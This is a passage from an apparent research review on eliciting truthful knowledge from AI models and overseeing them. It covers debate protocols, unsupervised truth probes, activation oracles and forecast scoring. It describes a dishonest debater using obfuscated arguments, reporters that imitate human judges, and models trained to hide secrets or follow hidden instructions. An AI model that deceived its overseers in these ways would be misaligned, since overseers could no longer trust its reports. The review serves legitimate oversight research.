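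After training, the researchers gave the model a label of zero suggestibility, which it had never seen. The rate at which it wrongly agreed fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine runs, and the runs varied a lot. In three of them, the model kept its habit of agreeing.

The other experiment tested political balance. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on responses written from four partisan perspectives, each with a label naming the perspective. They then asked it for unbiased responses. The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model, before any partisan training, scored 82.0%, though it refused to answer more often. The labels thus recovered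 a little under half of the even-handedness lost in training without them. One Claude model wrote the partisan texts and a related one graded the results, so *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* treats the numbers as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size.

Both experiments give some support to the idea, but neither reproduces the difficulty of the SmartVault problem. In the addition task, every prompt with s below 1 rewarded the model for correcting the user, so a label of zero continued a trend it had already seen. In the SmartVault, no training example can show how a judge reacts to tampering that only a perfect judge would notice. A reporter given a description of such a judge might start translating the predictor's knowledge, or it might work out what a person with a few more cameras would conclude. Results on one-digit sums can't show which it would do.

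### Debate

AI systems can also help people check answers. In an AI debate, one system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human decides which has won. Both systems learn from that decision. The human needs to understand only the point on which the argument ends, not the whole answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a software library, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the first AI described. The first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation doesn't apply because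 the working system runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version the system runs.

Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed debate in 2018 and proved that, under ideal conditions, a judge with limited computing power can correctly decide problems far too complex to solve alone. Their proof assumes two powerful debaters who recursively break a problem into smaller ones until one is simple enough for the judge to decide. Debate could reduce the number of situations in which the evaluator is wrong. Theorem 5.2 still applies if any such situation remains, but a reporter that simulates a very well-informed judge does less damage than one that simulates a viewer of a single camera.

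### Arguments that nobody can untangle

The ideal conditions include unlimited computing power for both debaters. Without it, recursive debate is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims that are each very hard to check. Suppose there are a hundred subclaims and exactly one is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but have no way to find the false subclaim. If she picks one at random, she has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the debate turns to a true subclaim, which the dishonest debater can safely defend. Elizabeth Barnes reported in 2020 that arguments like this had appeared unprompted in experiments with debate.

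One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the software change, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge and debaters only have to examine a small part of the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules instead. The prover, Alice, breaks the problem into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability rather than having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

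In the example with a hundred subclaims, Bob could give each a probability of 99%. Neither he nor Alice can identify the false subclaim, so she can't show that 99% is far too high for it, and 99% is almost right for each of the others. But Bob's probabilities imply that on average one of the hundred subclaims is false, which undermines an argument that needs all of them, so Alice loses unless she produces a better argument.

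Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover can always win if she has a stable way of breaking the problem into parts she can solve. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's, whether or not the argument is stable. An argument is stable if very small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. A chain of a hundred essential steps is unstable because 1% doubts about each step add up. Evidence from a hundred software tests can be stable if the code would probably still be right even if a few of the tests were worthless.

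The protocol also rejects correct arguments if they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. It could be a major limitation for long-term questions, since forecasts over a century often depend on long arguments in which every step must hold.

The first version of the proof also had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers who joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version is from July 2026.

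The theory of debate is better developed than the evidence on how much it helps actual judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention some positive signs from earlier experiments on standard data sets. In most of those experiments, a language model was the judge as well as both debaters. A judge who does better after hearing a debate gives some reason for optimism about the diamond, but standard data sets come with known answers, so the experiments haven't tested questions whose answers nobody has.

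### Debating a word with no settled meaning

All of these protocols end with a human judgement on some small point, so they need that point to have an answer. Suppose two AIs debate whether a plan would lead to a good society in three hundred years. They agree that most people in that society let a machine adjust their wishes each morning so that they look forward to the day ahead. One debater argues that these people are free because each of them chose the machine as an adult, and the other argues that nobody with adjusted wishes is free. They can also debate how the machine works and whether people can switch it off, but the judge still has to decide whether such a person is free, and can't settle that by looking up a fact.

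Brown-Cohen and colleagues take these judgements as given. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a device that receives a question and immediately returns yes or no, and their guarantees concern what follows from its answers. If the judge considers the people free, a good debate will work out what this implies for the society as a whole. A judge who considers them unfree counts as a different oracle, and the same protocol would lead her just as reliably to a different verdict. The oracle also always gives the same answer to a question, but one reader of the 2021 report pointed out that real people may answer differently depending on what they heard first.

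The stability condition gives some protection against a clever debater winning on a technicality. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend it partly because human judgements are imprecise, so people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact way many imprecise claims fit together. If the verdict on the society changes when "free" becomes slightly less likely to apply, the argument that the society is good will fail. So will a similar argument that it is bad. The condition therefore doesn't help someone who has to choose between two such societies.

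Debate could still be useful in such a case by showing what the disagreement depends on. Whether people can switch the machine off and whether anyone pressed them to install it are both narrow questions. If the answers are bad enough, the judges can reject the plan without a theory of freedom, and if the answers are good, they at least know that they disagree about what "freedom" means.

### Clear meaning, costly checking

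Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes pure mathematics as a field where statements are true or false with almost no ambiguity. Mathematics should therefore be a good test of whether clear meaning is enough to make answers easy to check.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts largely produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced them as new results on open problems. They fall into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, whereas experts normally need months or years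 to review a major result.

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims. The three withdrawals reflect only errors found by the next day, so they aren't an estimate of how many errors the manuscripts contain.

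Debate works well for flaws like a sign error. An expert may take a long time to find one, but once somebody points to the line, other mathematicians can check it quickly. A general warning is much less useful. The Information Age article reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about the release, called at least one prominent result a serious hallucination that needed a complete expert audit. The quoted verdict doesn't name a faulty step, so a mathematician who wanted to know which model was right would still have to check the whole paper.

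Some of the papers are also hard to read. The same article describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems on the list but couldn't understand the solution. Infobae reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and that only one had a formal verification.

That verification uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about errors in the majority that lack one. People still have to check that the formal statement of each verified result means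 what the paper claims, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

Lean comes close to the kind of evaluator that Theorem 5.2 doesn't cover, because it almost never accepts an invalid proof of a claim written in its language. A reporter that learned to predict which proofs Lean accepts would be predicting which proofs are valid, so the simulator would do no harm. This works only for claims that someone has formalised. A claim without a Lean proof may be false, or it may be true but not yet proved in Lean.

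Questions about the distant future have no comparable checker. The question of whether any humans will be alive in a century is about as clear as a theorem, but no one can prove the answer, and people could grade a model's answer only when it is too late to train that model. People who train a reporter for such questions have to use labels from easier questions, and Theorem 5.2 applies in full to that training.

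## Eliciting answers without human labels

If human labels can't be trusted outside the easy cases, a developer might try to do without them. A language model that predicts text well has probably learned to distinguish true statements from false ones, because whether a statement is true affects what people write next. Some methods search for that distinction inside the model, using general properties of truth instead of a list of correct answers. These methods would be especially useful for broad questions, for which nobody has such a list.

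### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then records the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, as the model reads each text.

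The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the first difference, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

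(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalises indecision, since otherwise the probe could answer 0.5 to everything. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average loss. For the question about cats, different probes might give these values:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
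| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the answer is that cats are not mammals, yet the loss is perfect. The method can therefore sort answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues treated as true whichever group gave the higher accuracy.

On ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. This suggested that a model's activations could be more reliable than its answers, though the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than misled it.

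Burns and colleagues require questions with well-defined answers. Suppose instead that the question is whether a society three centuries from now would be good, and that the word "good" has no settled application to it. A probe that gives both answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while a firm yes or no has a loss of zero. Training therefore pushes the probe to give a firm answer even though neither answer is warranted.

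### Other features with the same loss

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't distinguish truth from other features, even for clear questions. A probe can use any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether they mention an animal. If it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for all other questions, it answers yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are whales fish?" with zero loss.

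The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the probes were supposed to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes perfectly distinguished the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompt instead included a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion, not the review's sentiment.

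In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism, so she misnamed the topic of short texts about companies but named other topics correctly. The prompt described this habit but didn't include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search made Alice's mistake about companies while classifying other topics well.

Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Those beliefs are also largely consistent, so adding more consistency conditions wouldn't necessarily identify the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues admit that their experiments don't prove that the probes found Alice's beliefs. For instance, when the prompt gave her opinion, the probes may only have detected whether two words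 in the prompt matched.

The human simulator is a similar obstacle, because a capable model would also represent what a typical judge believes. In the diamond example, researchers could stage a theft that judges can't see and check whether a probe had found the model's belief or the judges'. When the question is whether a distant society is good, a probe might find a libertarian's view or a utilitarian's, and no staged test would show that it was the wrong one.

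### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results with a stronger requirement than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It gives a labelled data set D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − I(D),

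where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the model's probability, and I(D) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other. The number α sets how much predictability counts against contradictions.

One illustration uses two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The second is that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of these rate honesty and cheating as more harmless, or lying and correct code. They score badly because a model given the label that honesty is more harmless predicts the same label for correct code. Of the other two, the labelling that rates honesty and correct code as more harmless scores better because it fits the model's understanding of "harmless".

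With thousands of examples, there are too many possible labellings to score them all, so the method searches for one that scores well. It starts by labelling a few examples at random, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that declines during the search. The method is therefore more willing to accept large drops in score early on, which lets it correct a poor start. It needs two to four steps per example on average. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the resulting labels, or show them to it as examples.

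| Task | Internal coherence maximisation | Contrast-consistent search | Supervised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) |
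| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | Not reported | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment after deleting the correct labels from the files. The blog task is the most relevant to elicitation because human annotators got only 60% right. On this task, the method brought out an ability that people lack and couldn't have taught with their labels.

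They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model itself judged which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and these labels guided its training. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code.

Wen and colleagues also built a task they expected the method to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, since nothing leads the model to connect good poetry with the sun. The method can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it represents the task.

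"Which reply is more harmless?" is at least partly a broad question, so this method handles broader questions than contrast-consistent search does. But the test counted an answer as right if it agreed with a majority of four people. At 68%, the method predicted ordinary opinion slightly better than training on one person's labels did, and a model can do that with a concept of harm learned from human writing. The method would probably label societies three centuries away coherently, using whatever idea of a good society is most prominent in that writing. If a sound judgement needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the labels could be just as coherent and as badly wrong as they were about the poems.

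### Testing under harder conditions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy for unsupervised elicitation methods. In the standard data sets, truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built data sets that each lack one of these properties.

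They imagined a developer who has unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a language model that hasn't been trained as an assistant. The methods they compared included contrast-consistent search and a probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the direction in which the "yes" and "no" activations differ most. They replaced internal coherence maximisation with bootstrapped prompting, which has similar accuracy but needs much less compute. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, reads its own labels, and labels the examples again. They also trained an easy-to-hard probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

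The first challenge was a feature more salient than truth. Each example had two solutions to a school maths problem, one of them correct. The researchers picked one solution at random and said in the prompt that a professor believed its answer. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. When the researchers instead added punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within five points of their usual accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

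Another data set had political statements, each with a fact-checker's verdict and a political leaning. The two were unrelated, so a method couldn't predict one from the other. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except ensembles of many PCA probes matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. This suggests that most of these methods may do poorly on questions about future societies, where opinions about what is true and what is desirable are likely to be hard to separate.

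The second challenge was unbalanced data. A developer who looks for rare sabotage will have mostly safe examples and won't know exactly how many. In this test, each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, and the malicious sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that used those examples scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use them, and it scored 0.87 with the larger of two models and 0.67 with the smaller.

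Training only on safe examples could cause trouble because "Yes, this is suspicious" is then always false, and subtracting the average "yes" activations may remove the falsehood along with the word. When every maths solution in the training data was wrong, the probes did as well as with balanced data, or better, although by the same argument they should have failed. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it. The probes did much worse when every solution was right.

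### Questions without a well-defined answer

The third challenge tests whether a method can distinguish narrow questions from broad ones. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They had another language model rewrite the political claims so that none could be labelled objectively right or wrong. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

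They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. Let G be the scores on maths, P the scores on politics, and X an equal mixture of the two. Then

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)².

Suppose a method gives half the maths solutions a score of +2 and the other half −2. Its relative confidence is 100% if it gives every political claim 0, 80% if it gives half of them +1 and half −1, and 50% if it gives half +2 and half −2, because it is then as confident about the political claims as about the maths.

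Every method without labels for this task scored below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well. In the example, 60% corresponds to political scores of about +1.6 and −1.6. The methods thus gave all questions the same kind of score, and users could not tell from it which questions lacked a well-defined answer.

Bootstrapped prompting and contrast-consistent search failed in different ways. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but was overconfident about politics, which is unsurprising because it has to label every example true or false and then learns from those labels. Contrast-consistent search mostly separated the examples by source, with maths scores on one side and political scores on the other, so its scores mostly reflected an example's subject rather than its degree of truth.

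Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on the correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for every political claim, and it did well. The model's activations therefore contain enough information to distinguish the two groups. But this is weak evidence that the model represents whether a question has an answer, because the probe could have learned to give 0.5 to any text without sums in it. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic. A more demanding test would use claims on a single subject, such as "The tax cut raised employment" and "The tax cut was fair".

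Even with a perfect result, a score of 0.5 could mean two things. For "Will any humans be alive in a century?", it would mean that the model can't predict the outcome, but for "Is this society good?", it might mean that the question has no settled answer. A method that passed the third challenge would help people notice that they had asked a broad question, but it wouldn't answer the question.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies for all three challenges. First, they trained a probe on both the consistency loss and the labelled easy examples, in the hope that the easy labels would rule out features unrelated to truth. Second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, in case some had found the right feature, and weighted each probe either by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the easy examples. Some combinations, including the PCA ensembles on the political statements, were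 less affected by distracting features. None was reliable across the three challenges, and none reached 60% relative confidence.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which had to judge each claim without first reasoning in writing. A newer model that reasons could presumably recognise a claim about gun rights as a value judgement if someone asked. But its developers would still have trouble testing it on the questions that matter most to them, because without correct labels they might not find out that the method had failed until they had acted on its answers.

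### Training a second model to explain the first

A probe gives one number for one kind of question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary words. Each trained model starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and placeholder symbols, and the researchers add the activations at the placeholders' positions.

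The explainer learned from about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the other model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, including "Is this statement true?" In the rest, the explainer had to predict the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. The prediction examples need no labels, but the questions about truth do, so this method still partly depends on answers that people can check.

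The researchers tested the explainer on models trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The explainer named the word in only 21% of cases, though the best earlier method of reading internal states managed just 4%. Another model followed instructions hidden in code in its prompt, and the explainer did only slightly better on it, with 59% against 52%. The explainer was not trained on activations from models with secrets, so these results show that it generalised beyond its training data.

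When such an explainer is asked whether a future society would be good, it is hard to know where its answer came from. The explainer couldn't have guessed the secret word from the prompt, so a correct answer is evidence that it read the activations. But it is itself a language model and could give a plausible opinion about a society without reading them. The activations may also contain no such judgment, since a model can forecast what a society will be like without judging whether it is good.

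### Separating facts from reported claims

All these methods examine models that learned from human writing, in which facts and opinions look much the same. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose separating the two before training. Their system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true. They haven't built it, and they describe what the separation step must achieve but don't give a finished procedure for it.

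That step records direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts. It records almost everything else as a communication act, such as "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward." This record is true even though the claim it reports is false. Users can then ask whether people would say that the Earth is accelerating upward, which a human simulator could answer, or whether it actually is, which calls for something like a direct translator.

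By "honest", Bengio and colleagues mean that the answers approximate the probabilities that follow from the evidence and a set of starting assumptions, and that the system doesn't choose them for their effects. Their argument that training would produce honest and accurate answers has four premises:

1. Separating facts from communication acts gives the system a well-defined set of probabilities to learn.
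2. Whenever somebody asserts something, the system must consider the truth of the assertion as a possible explanation of why they made it. This should favour explaining the world over imitating people.
3. With enough computation, the system's answers approach the probabilities that follow from the evidence.
4. With enough computation, cases in which the system is confident but those probabilities aren't become vanishingly rare.

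The second premise is the main defense against the human simulator. Suppose a hundred newspapers report that a river has flooded. A real flood would explain all the reports at once. Without one, the system would need a separate reason for each report, or a hoax that fooled every newspaper. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system will usually favor true explanations because they are simpler in this way, but they say experiments must check this. They also accept that the design doesn't completely solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the system may have internal representations that it can't express in statements.

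The argument is much weaker for the claim that torture is wrong. The first premise works for records of what people said, since everyone can agree that a certain person called torture wrong. But users can ask the system about torture itself only if "Torture is wrong" is a valid statement, meaning one that is either true or false. Bengio and colleagues exclude "Red is the best color" because it expresses a preference. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims also only express preferences, and whoever builds the system has to take a side, at least in practice, before anyone can ask it whether torture is wrong.

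Suppose the builders allow the statement. Under the second premise, the system considers whether people condemn torture because it is wrong. But sympathy for victims, upbringing and laws may explain the condemnation equally well, whether or not there is also a moral fact. If so, the evidence would hardly change the probability that torture is wrong, which would depend mostly on the starting assumptions. The third and fourth premises ensure only that the system reports this probability accurately, so an honest report could still give people no good reason to change their minds.

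Bengio and colleagues limit their guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false, and say the system might not arrive at the moral truth even if there is one. Their proposed safety check, which blocks an action if the predicted risk of a specified harm is too high, also relies on people to specify what counts as harm. If people list torture, the system can estimate the risk that a plan would lead to it, and they can reject the plan without asking the system about morality. They can't do the same for harm to an unfamiliar form of life until they have decided what would harm it and whether that matters.

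## Predictions about the distant future

Some long-term questions are only about what will happen, not whether it is good. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes a question from 1997, when 34 people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within the next 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The question is equally clear for all four periods, but we may not know the answer for the 100-year period until 2097, which is too late to train a model that answers it today.

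### When a distant question becomes broad

The nuclear question is narrow even though it won't be resolved for a long time, as is the question of whether any humans will be alive in a century. The forecasting website Metaculus has collected many such questions. *Forecasting Our World in Data the Next 100 Years* describes a tournament in which 20 professional forecasters and members of the public predicted statistics on technology, development and social progress over the next century.

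The distance of a prediction matters when the world has time to change so much that the words in the question no longer clearly apply. One example is "Will most adults work in 2300?" Suppose that machines then make everything people need, and that people spend their mornings on tasks a machine has invented to keep them occupied, in return for tokens. Someone who knew every detail could still be unsure whether to call this work. "Will France have a government?" could be just as unclear if software drafted and enforced every rule, and citizens could veto the rules but never did.

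A questioner can replace a word that may not clearly apply in the distant future, such as "work", with something more definite, such as whether most adults get most of their income from tasks they are free to refuse. The new question is narrow, but it may not cover what the questioner wanted to know. Someone who asked about work to find out whether people would feel useful learns little from the source of their income. Another option is to ask for three probabilities, say 50% for yes, 30% for no and 20% for a future in which the word no longer clearly applies. Most of the question then stays narrow, and the questioner can see from the third probability how much of it doesn't.

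Old forecasts also have more ordinary defects. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, cites a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and the forecast didn't specify how close it had to be to count as right. Forecasters can also choose a statistic that a government agency later stops measuring reliably. These defects make a forecast hard to check, but its subject is still clear, and more careful wording can prevent many of them.

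### Why scoring needs an outcome

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score,

(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, her expected score is

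p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she reports p. Someone who believes the probability is 20% therefore expects a score of 0.16 if she reports 20% and 0.1825 if she reports 5%.

For catastrophes, the Brier score gives forecasters little reason to distinguish between small probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.01% scores almost 1. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event with forecast probability f happens, gives these forecasts 4.6 and 9.2. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for extreme risks because it penalizes forecasters much more for giving a very low probability to something that then happens.

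Applying either rule requires knowing the outcome, x. A model's developers can use the rules for questions that resolve next month, but for a question about 2097 they need a substitute for x.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) evaluates forecasts by comparing them with other people's forecasts instead of the eventual outcome. It divides people with good track records into two teams. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median forecast, so she can learn her score the same day, even if the question is about the next century.

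Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 20%, but expects the other team's median to be 5%.

| What she reports | Loss under reciprocal scoring | Expected Brier score, given her own belief |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0225 | 0.1600 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.1825 |

She loses 0.0225 under reciprocal scoring if she reports her belief, the same amount she would expect to lose under the Brier score if she reported something else.

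Karger and colleagues argue that this conflict need not arise. In their model, a forecaster cares about the truth to a degree α and about the prize to a degree π. If her own best estimate is B and she expects the others to average M, her best report is

(αB + πM) / (α + π).

With equal weights, the forecaster in the example would report 12.5%. But the model also assumes that everyone gets one unbiased piece of evidence about the right answer and that nobody starts with an opinion. Each person then expects the others' average to equal her own belief, so B equals M and the honest report wins the prize.

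In practice, a forecaster may expect the others to be biased or to lack information that she has. Karger and colleagues would address bias by recruiting only forecasters with strong records, and they suggest large teams to make it more likely that someone else has the same information. Suppose she has read a useful article in a language few people know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should use the article in her forecast.

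That reply works for an article, but not for knowledge that no one on the other team could find or understand, which is the kind people most want to elicit from an AI. If developers scored a reporter by its distance from the median human forecast, they would be deliberately training a human simulator.

Forecasters may also all settle on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that one forecaster always works hard, and they expect hard work to lead everyone to the same number, only the agreement on 500 million is stable.

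The method did well in an experiment with short-term questions. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group with prizes for accuracy did slightly better than the group with prizes for matching the superforecasters (−0.61 against −0.51).

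These participants were trying to match the forecasts of a panel whose members had proved themselves on similar questions, and nobody has such a panel for questions about the next century. In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams' forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues think the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight. The convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since the teams were competing to match each other.

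The second study also had to separate a policy's effects from the conditions that lead governments to adopt it. Forecasters may expect more deaths if a government requires masks than if it doesn't, even if they are sure that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is bad. Karger and colleagues therefore told forecasters to assume that the policy began immediately with everything else unchanged. People who ask an AI about a plan need the same precaution, or they may reject a good plan because people tend to adopt such plans in bad times.

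Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose pairing every question that takes decades to resolve with a reciprocal question that gives immediate feedback. They call the outcome the gold standard and agreement with good forecasters the silver standard. They would trust the silver standard only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict real outcomes.

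### Bayesian truth serum and self-resolving markets

The forecaster who believed 20% had to use one number both to state her view and to guess the views of others. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks for these separately. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Part of her score depends on how accurate this prediction is. The other part is

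ln(actual share giving her answer / share that people predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric average over everyone.

Suppose people are asked whether the world will have a single government in 2200. Everyone predicts that 20% will answer yes, but 30% do. Those who answered yes get a score of ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and those who answered no get ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. This encourages honesty because a rational person treats her own opinion as some evidence about what others think. Someone who expects a world government should therefore expect more people to agree with her than the average person predicts. This argument requires a large group whose members started from the same assumptions.

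According to Karger and colleagues, later work found that the Bayesian truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest. But the method rewards sincere opinions whether or not they are right. If most people share a mistaken belief about the next two centuries, it can get them to report that belief faithfully. A sincere answer would be enough from an AI that knows more than its questioners, but the AI's score would still depend on how many others give the same answer.

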